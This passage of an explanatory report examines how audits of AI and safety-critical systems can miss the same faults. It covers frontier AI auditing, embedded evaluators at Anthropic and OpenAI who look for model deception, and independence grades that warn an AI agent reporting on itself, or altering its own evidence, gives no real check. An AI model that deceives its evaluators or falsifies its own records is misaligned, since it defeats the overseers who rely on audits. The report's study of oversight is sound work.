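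| A public body assigns the auditor | The Gujarat experiment | The public body | It needs many interchangeable auditors |
| A regulator's own staff work on site | Resident examiners at large banks; resident inspectors at nuclear plants | The regulator | Inspectors may come to think like the staff |

An internal auditor can be harder to silence if they report to the board rather than to the managers under review. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) recommends considering a mixed arrangement, in which a chief auditor inside the company brings in outside specialists. An inside team can see secrets that a company wouldn't show outsiders, but its independence is easier to doubt.

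Resident inspectors avoid part of this trade-off because they see daily work but answer to someone else. After a few years, though, they may accept the plant's habits as normal and miss the same faults as the people they inspect. Publicly appointed auditors still share a paymaster. If a regulator has already approved a product, every auditor it appoints may hesitate to report that the approval was a mistake.

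Credit ratings show what can happen when the company being rated pays. The agencies' shared assumptions about house prices contributed heavily to the failures of 2007–08, but some of the agencies' more accurate judgements also seem not to have reached their published ratings. Griffin and Tang, in a 2011 study of a single agency cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that the surveillance team, which monitored existing ratings, judged pools of debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia, also in 2011, compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

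In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to require payment upfront. This makes it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee after a bad rating, but the issuer still chose the agency. In corporate auditing, three former heads of the US securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

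### Assurance levels for general-purpose models

Hospitals and banks increasingly build on general-purpose models from a few developers. If an auditor keeps quiet about a fault in one of those models, all of the developer's customers may inherit it.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose regular outside audits of the companies with the most capable models. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust:

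- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular system. The proposal recommends this as a baseline for all frontier developers.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and covers risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

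The levels would help a hospital or bank judge how much weight to give an audit. But they mainly concern what a company could hide from its auditor, and an auditor with full access can still keep quiet about problems. Brundage and colleagues separately propose disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body to audit the auditors. They are less definite about payment, and call for urgent work on alternatives to fees from the audited company. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate frontier models, so they know the work well but also stand to gain from more of it.

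### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had started. Under the company's criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in it or depend on it financially. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

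In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. These terms were better than those of an earlier review of several companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies could withdraw from that review partway through, and METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions.

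Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR, so its independence matters more. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close friends at AI companies (as METR had itself disclosed), and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and METR's openness about the redactions counts in its favour. But the objection about access still holds, because Anthropic invited its evaluators voluntarily, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

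OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are unusually clear:

- The pilot lasts six weeks, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI.
- OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
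- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report.

OpenAI has removed the fee, which was a large part of the problem in Gujarat, but it still controls which reviewers get access, what they see and some of what they publish. The full report to the board committee is a useful safeguard, provided the committee acts on it.

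In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. One of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Von Arx values such interviews because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. Restricting them could therefore cause assessors to miss problems and make it harder for them to report what they find.

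OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot that involved six people for four months and included a right to explain its limits publicly. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) seems fair in welcoming the programme, which OpenAI adopted voluntarily, while agreeing that it falls short of Altman's promise.

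A hospital will learn little from these pilots about its own use of a model. Apollo Research and Transluce are looking for behaviour such as deception, and neither has announced plans to test whether a model misreads X-rays.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team that checks the safeguards, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding.

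In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules about who qualifies. The criticism is still right, and the evaluators' differing terms at Anthropic and OpenAI support it.

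A narrow scope can make even a compulsory audit ineffective. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the American digital-rights group CDT, cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have covered too little to change how employers behave.

Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the assessors' work. Independent review resembles the back-checks in Gujarat and could help a lot. Qualifications alone would probably do less, because Gujarat already required its auditors to have relevant degrees and certificates when 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance. None of these remedies would stop an AI company from choosing and paying its own auditor.

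## How can reviews be arranged so that they fail differently?

Changing who pays an auditor can remove a reason to keep quiet about faults, but an honest auditor can still miss the same faults as other reviewers. Hospitals, banks and railways can reduce this overlap by changing what their reviewers look at, what they share and who acts on the results. Most of the proposals are expensive to carry out, and hardly anyone has tested them on real audits.

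### Measuring the overlap first

Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to find out how often their doctors and a language model make the same mistakes before they adopt the model. Their paired-error audit has four steps:

1. A doctor writes down a diagnosis and a plan for each case without seeing the model's answer.
2. The hospital runs the model on the same information, using a locked version that nobody can change during the audit.
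3. Reviewers score both answers against a reference standard that the hospital chose in advance.
4. They count the cases in which both were right, only the doctor was wrong, only the model was wrong, or both were wrong.

In an invented example with 1,000 cases, the doctor alone is wrong in 8.0%, the model alone in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
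| Doctor wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases, or about 7. The audit found 15 (95% confidence interval 9 to 25), 2.1 times as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected under independence. The limit here would be about 8.6 cases, so the model fails. They also want a tighter limit for cases where a mistake could cause serious harm.

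The biggest practical problem is sample size. If the confidence interval includes the limit, the hospital has to check more cases or restrict how it uses the model. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a doctor and a model whose errors are independent would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits, and 60% of audits with 20,000 cases. This is because shared errors are so rare. An independent pair makes about 7 shared errors in 1,000 cases, but a 1,000-case audit would have to find no more than 2 for the whole interval to fall below the limit of 8.6. If a doctor needs ten minutes to check a case, 20,000 cases would take about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. The hospital would have to repeat the audit after any major update to the model.

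The suggested limit also seems too strict. In the example, the model was right on 80 of the 95 cases the doctor got wrong, or 84%. An independent model with the same accuracy would have been right on 92.5% of them. Many hospitals would welcome a second reader that caught 84% of their doctors' mistakes, yet it would fail under this limit. The share of mistakes caught is probably a better basis for the decision, and 1,000 cases are enough to estimate it fairly well (the 95% interval is about 76% to 90%).

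This benefit is only potential, however, because a doctor may ignore the model when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat the audit with doctors who can see the model's answers. If the doctor and the model disagree, Amoei and colleagues would send the case to a second doctor who has seen neither answer.

An audit can't find errors that its reference standard shares. If a hospital scored sepsis diagnoses against discharge codes, and both the doctor and the model missed sepsis in a patient without a fever, the audit would count both as correct.

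A bank could run a similar exercise by planting errors in a copy of its credit model and giving the copy to two validators separately. This avoids relying on uncertain labels, but whoever plants the errors will tend to choose familiar kinds.

### Grading independence

It costs much less to ask what the reviewers have in common. Ghanem and Al-Bander score this from 0 to 3 on three scales, which they designed for audits of AI agents:

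| Score | Who controls the auditor? | What does the auditor's AI share with the audited system? | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, prompts and tools | The system, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the AI provider, because they control the logs |
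| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only by inventing records at the start |
| 3 | Someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor | No AI component, and the auditor has its own route to the data | Only someone who can break into the secure hardware that made the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. For example, if a regulator appointed an auditor who then ran the company's own AI model on the company's own account of events, the scores would be 3, 0 and 0, and the audit would get a 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander justify this rule by pointing out that anyone who wants an undeserved pass needs to exploit only one weakness. If a company won't disclose which components its system uses, the audit can score no more than 1 on the second scale.

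In their main example, a company uses an AI agent to match each invoice against a purchase order and a delivery receipt. A supplier's invoice arrives a second time with different payee details, and the agent misses the duplicate. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate the chance that an audit would both catch and report it:

| Audit | Scores | Overall grade | Chance of catching and reporting the duplicate |
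|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% |
| An internal team uses a second agent from the same model family | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% |
| An outside firm uses the same model family, with tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| An internal team uses different models, fixed matching rules and the most secure records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 60% |
| An outside firm uses another vendor's model, with tamper-evident records | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
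| An outside firm uses different models, fixed matching rules and the most secure records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 90% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these percentages from assumed parameters, not from measurements of real audits. For example, the 5.9% assumes that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a common cause (the beta factor), which leaves the auditor a 9.9% chance of catching the duplicate. It also assumes that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. Other plausible values give anything from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 90% in the last row assumes that a fixed rule always catches the duplicate and that an outside firm reports nine findings in ten.

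Even within the model, the overall grade can be misleading. The internal team with scores of 1, 3 and 3 gets a lower grade than the outside firm with 2, 2 and 2, but it is more likely to catch and report the duplicate. A 2 for control and a 2 for shared components don't give the same amount of protection, so basing the grade on the lowest score is somewhat arbitrary. Ghanem and Al-Bander admit this and want auditors to publish all three scores. That seems right, because a buyer can then see which weakness matters for the system being audited.

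An audit can also score highly without examining the right things. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a badly designed audit with a high grade provides only "well-attested irrelevance". A company that applied their scheme to its own records of web pages found that 74 of its readings had stopped at exactly the size limit of its reading tool. Those records could have passed every test for tampering and still left out part of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander then added a requirement that each important record state what it covers.

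### Two lines of evidence

Reviewers are less likely to miss the same faults if they use different kinds of evidence. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) works out how much confidence a second line of evidence adds. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had already used a two-part argument for its protection software, but nobody had a theory of how much such arguments help.

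Suppose engineers claim that a shutdown system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. They run 4,603 tests without a failure, which gives 99% confidence in the claim if the tests resemble real use. If an assessor is only 99% sure that they do, the doubt about the claim rises from 1% to about 2%. More tests of the same kind can't remove the added doubt.

A second line of evidence with different assumptions might remove it. Let α be the doubt that remains even when a line's assumptions are true, and let r be the chance that both lines' assumptions are false. If the assessor cautiously assumes that two valid lines are no better than one, then

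doubt in the claim = α(1 − r) + r

Bloomfield and Littlewood set α at 10% and gave each line's assumptions a 10% chance of being false. One line then gives 81% confidence, and the benefit of a second depends on how often the two sets of assumptions fail together:

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from two lines |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
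| 1% | 89.1% |
| 0% | 90% |

If the assumptions always fail together, the second line adds nothing.

Very different kinds of evidence can give more confidence. Suppose the second line of evidence is a mathematical proof that the program does what its written specification requires. The proof leaves no doubt if the specification is right, but there is a 10% chance that the specification is wrong. Testing alone gives 81% confidence and the proof alone gives 90%. Together they give 98.1%, provided their assumptions are independent. But people who misunderstood how a power station works could easily write the wrong specification and also choose the wrong tests.

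*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) builds this link into a fuller model. A test needs some way of judging whether each output is right, and whoever wrote a wrong specification may well judge the outputs wrongly too. In one of the paper's examples, testing and proof each leave a doubt of 12% on their own, and using both cuts it by nearly two thirds, to 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts, as if they were independent, would have given 1.4%.

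In a stranger example, a successful proof makes the assessor less confident. The assessor starts out 80% sure of the claim, and 10,006 tests without a failure raise this to 99.96%. When the proof also succeeds, confidence falls to 96.7%. Without the tests, the same proof would have raised it from 80% to 96.6%.

This happens because the assessor thought the program had only about a 1% chance of being completely free of faults, so a successful proof is surprising. One explanation is that the specification is wrong, since in this model any program passes when checked against a wrong specification. The assessor's probability that the specification is wrong therefore rises from 0.03% to nearly 4%. A teacher might likewise check the answer key if a whole class got full marks on a very hard exam. If the specification is wrong, the engineers probably judged the tests wrongly too, so the 10,006 passes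 now count for less.

Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the beliefs in this example look unrealistic, and take no position on whether real experts would ever reason this way. The example gives a hospital a reason to check the reference standard when several reviewers find nothing wrong with a complicated system, but it shouldn't discourage anyone from collecting more evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby offer a simpler calculation for safety cases. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%, the doubts are 5% and 10%, which multiply to 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. But if the assessor is only 90% sure that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, overall confidence falls to 89.5%. This is too pessimistic, because it is lower than the confidence from testing alone, and overlap between the methods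 doesn't make the tests any worse. For lines of evidence that overlap heavily, Bloomfield and Rushby use only the stronger one, which would give 95% here. That seems a sensible default for anyone who can't show that two reviews are independent.

### Test data that developers can't see

An auditor can reduce the chance of missing the same faults as the developer by testing on cases the developer has never seen. The auditor collects them from places that supplied no training data, has someone else label them, and sets the pass mark in advance. The developer hands over a locked model and gets back only a summary of the results.

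Testing many versions of a program on the same cases can also inflate the best version's score. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions, each of which really detects 90% of collapsed lungs, and tries them all on the same 100 cases. By luck alone, the best version will score about 95% on average, which overstates its detection rate by about five percentage points. Limiting the number of attempts and regularly supplying new cases would prevent most of this.

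There is good evidence for testing on outside data, though it comes from studies of models and not from comparisons of audit methods. For example, Epic's sepsis model scored much lower in the University of Michigan's test than in Epic's own documents. But new cases don't protect against old labelling habits, as the hospital committee in the sepsis example found when it used its own discharge codes.

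Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders can't correct errors in a test they can't see. Researchers could find the wrong answers in MedCalc-Bench only because the benchmark was public. If a regulator had kept it secret, those errors might have lasted for years. Auditors could get most of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by keeping each set of cases secret while it is in use and publishing it when they replace it.

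### Tests under changed conditions

Tests on ordinary cases reveal little about how reviewers perform when conditions change. In the earlier two-state model, a hospital that planted 1,000 faults in ordinary cases would probably find no more than one joint miss. If it planted 100 in changed conditions, when each reviewer misses 60%, it should find about 36 joint misses. It must then allow for how rare those conditions are in real use.

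For a sepsis alert, the changes might include a bad flu season, a new transplant ward or a different coding system. For a language model, they could be as small as reordering the notes. Amoei and colleagues cite a study in which models' accuracy shifted when the same clinical information was given in a different order.

Conditions change for human reviewers too. In a survey of 6,695 physicians that Amoei and colleagues also cite, those with burnout or fatigue more often reported making major errors. A hospital that relies on radiologists to catch a program's mistakes should therefore test the radiologists both in the morning and at the end of a night shift.

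With this approach, testers can change only what occurs to them. Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX, for example, left out the alarms that accompany a real sensor failure. People from outside the project or a list of past accidents in the industry may help testers think of more changes.

### Fixed rule-based checks

An ordinary program can find some faults without another AI model or an expert. For example, it can reject a second invoice for the same purchase order, or a switching plan that would overload a power line. Such a program shares no training data or model family with the AI it checks.

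There is also a mathematical reason to like simple checks. Two complicated systems tend to fail on the same hard cases, so their failure rates can't simply be multiplied. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complicated system paired with one so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, give the resulting bound:

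P(both fail) ≤ P(complicated system fails) × P(simple system is not perfect)

The two numbers can be multiplied here because the second is the chance that the simple system has any fault at all, rather than a failure rate, and this chance doesn't vary from case to case. The bound holds even if a faulty simple system fails every time the complicated one does. For example, if an AI agent misses 1 duplicate invoice in 100 and there is a 10% chance that the matching rule contains a mistake, the chance that both miss a given duplicate is at most 1 in 1,000.

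The 10% is still someone's judgement, and an accountant who misunderstands the invoices may be too optimistic about both numbers. The rule must also suit the fault. A rule that flags two invoices with the same payee would miss the duplicate in Ghanem and Al-Bander's example, because the payee details had changed.

Ghanem and Al-Bander point out two other ways a fixed check can share a fault with the system it checks. The check and the system may read the same incomplete data, and the person who wrote the check may misunderstand the task in the same way as the person who set up the system. A fixed check also finds only the faults it was written to find. Nobody can write one for a collapsed lung on an X-ray, so fixed checks are much more useful in accounting and on power grids than in radiology.

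### Monitoring, and authority to switch a system off

No test covers everything, so someone has to track what happens to real patients or borrowers and be able to act on it. Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital keep checking samples of cases after it adopts a model. It would look for a rise in errors that the model and doctors both make, or a fall in the proportion of doctors' errors that the model catches. Either can happen while the model's average accuracy improves, if a growing proportion of its remaining errors are ones doctors also make. Named people could pause the tool, and they would have to order a new audit after a major update or a warning sign.

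This kind of monitoring is slow. Suppose shared errors double from 1.5% to 3% of cases, and the hospital checks 100 cases a month. After 270 cases, or nearly three months, it would expect about 4 shared errors at the old rate and 8 at the new one. If it acts when it finds 8, its chance of noticing the rise by then is only slightly better than even, and it has about a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Simple counts, such as alerts per day, can reveal some problems much sooner.

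The choice of outcome matters as much as the speed. For a sepsis alert, deaths and transfers to intensive care are better measures than discharge codes, which can leave out the patients the alert misses.

The case for giving someone clear authority rests on a few incidents, such as the Michigan committee's decision to switch off its sepsis alerts and Waymo's late suspension of its service in San Francisco. Neither shows how much harm an earlier decision would have prevented.

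Switching a tool off can also hurt people, particularly if staff depend on it. A hospital should decide beforehand how the ward will work without the tool. It would also be wise to let someone other than the manager who bought the tool decide whether to switch it off.

### Diversity or accuracy?

Buyers who want different reviewers may have to accept less accurate ones, and evidence from AI models suggests that this is often a bad trade when reviewers vote. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every trio from pools of 20 to 30 models on three sets of questions. In every trio, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong. Yet the majority vote beat the best member in only 9.95%, 4.68% and 0.61% of trios on the three sets.

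A vote among three reviewers is wrong whenever at least two of them are. If D is the average share of questions that a pair both get wrong, and F is the share that all three get wrong, then

share of questions the vote gets wrong = 3D − 2F

Suppose D is 4% and F is 2%. The vote is wrong on 8% of questions. That is an improvement if the best member is wrong on 10%, but a reviewer who is wrong on 6% would do better alone.

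Kim also found that one measure of diversity, the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, almost entirely reflects how inaccurate the models are. A buyer who used it to choose the most diverse panel would mostly choose the least accurate models. But on two of the three question sets, trios with fewer joint errors tended to gain more from voting than other trios of similar accuracy. The result on the third set was too uncertain to show whether this held.

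*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a similar result for a larger panel. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. Some evidence does favor mixed panels. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), the two most accurate panels of three AI judges each combined models from three companies. But *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that the gain from mixing model families almost disappeared on tests where the models were equally strong.

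Voting is usually the wrong rule for an audit, though. When one reviewer reports a fault in a train's brakes, the railway should investigate even if two others saw nothing. The relevant measure is therefore how often all the reviewers miss a fault. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so a panel's members can together find many more right answers than a vote would select. Someone still has to work out which reviewer is right, but this is often easier for a specific fault than for a general question.

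Suppose a hospital's first reviewer misses 10% of faults, and the hospital will investigate anything that either reviewer reports. With invented figures for the second reviewer, the formula for joint misses gives:

| Second reviewer | Misses alone | Error correlation with the first | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but similar | 5% | 0.5 | 3.8% |
| Weaker but different | 15% | 0.1 | 2.6% |
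| Much weaker but different | 30% | 0.1 | 4.4% |

The different reviewer is the better choice if it misses fewer than about 25% of faults. But if the hospital can also replace its first reviewer, two of the accurate kind would both miss the same 2.6% of faults, assuming the same correlation of 0.5. If it can afford only one reviewer, it should choose the most accurate.

A second check can raise the error rate among approved items if it produces false alarms. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an analysis of a second check that misses everything the first one missed and also blocks some good items. For example, if 1,000 invoices pass the first check and 20 of them are bad, the error rate is 2.0%. A second check that blocks 50 good invoices and no bad ones raises it to 2.1% (20 of 950), and staff have to handle complaints from 50 suppliers.

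Studies disagree on whether adding a doctor improves on an AI model alone. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model alone scored 90%, slightly more than the doctors who worked with it, although the difference could have been chance. Every model that Zöller and colleagues tested improved when they added one physician's answer. The two studies used different models, but they also combined answers differently. Zöller and colleagues combined separate answers by a fixed rule, while in the trial one side saw the other's answer first. This is some reason to keep reviewers apart until each has written down a judgement.

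*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues that covered 52 studies of health care teams combining people and AI. The teams outperformed both the person and the AI working alone less often than expected. They did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI passed the case to the other.

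It is also hard to know in advance which kinds of difference will help. In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) reviewed what engineers had tried and concluded that existing knowledge didn't support any strong general recommendations.

### What it costs

Assurance can cost more than the system. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a safety-critical system on the Paris RER railway that had about 20,000 lines of code and took 100 person-years of safety assessment. When assessment takes that much effort, anyone considering a second line of evidence has to weigh it against improving the first.

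Engineers have had the same argument about whether to write several versions of a program. The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) describes a 2001 article by Lui Sha, who asked whether to spend a fixed budget on one reliable program or on three that vote, and concluded that one is almost always better. Littlewood and colleagues found that three voting programs failed far less often than one, but their comparison didn't hold the budget fixed, so the two findings are compatible. A hospital that can pay for 100 hours of review faces Sha's choice, because any hours given to a second reviewer are taken from the first.

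The proposals require very different amounts of time and money. In an afternoon, a hospital can ask a vendor where its labels came from, and a programmer may need a few days to write a matching rule for invoices. Almost no hospital could run a paired-error audit with 20,000 cases alone, but if 50 hospitals use the same model, each could contribute 400. They would need to agree on a reference standard, and because a mistake in it would affect all 50, they should spend some of the money on checking it.
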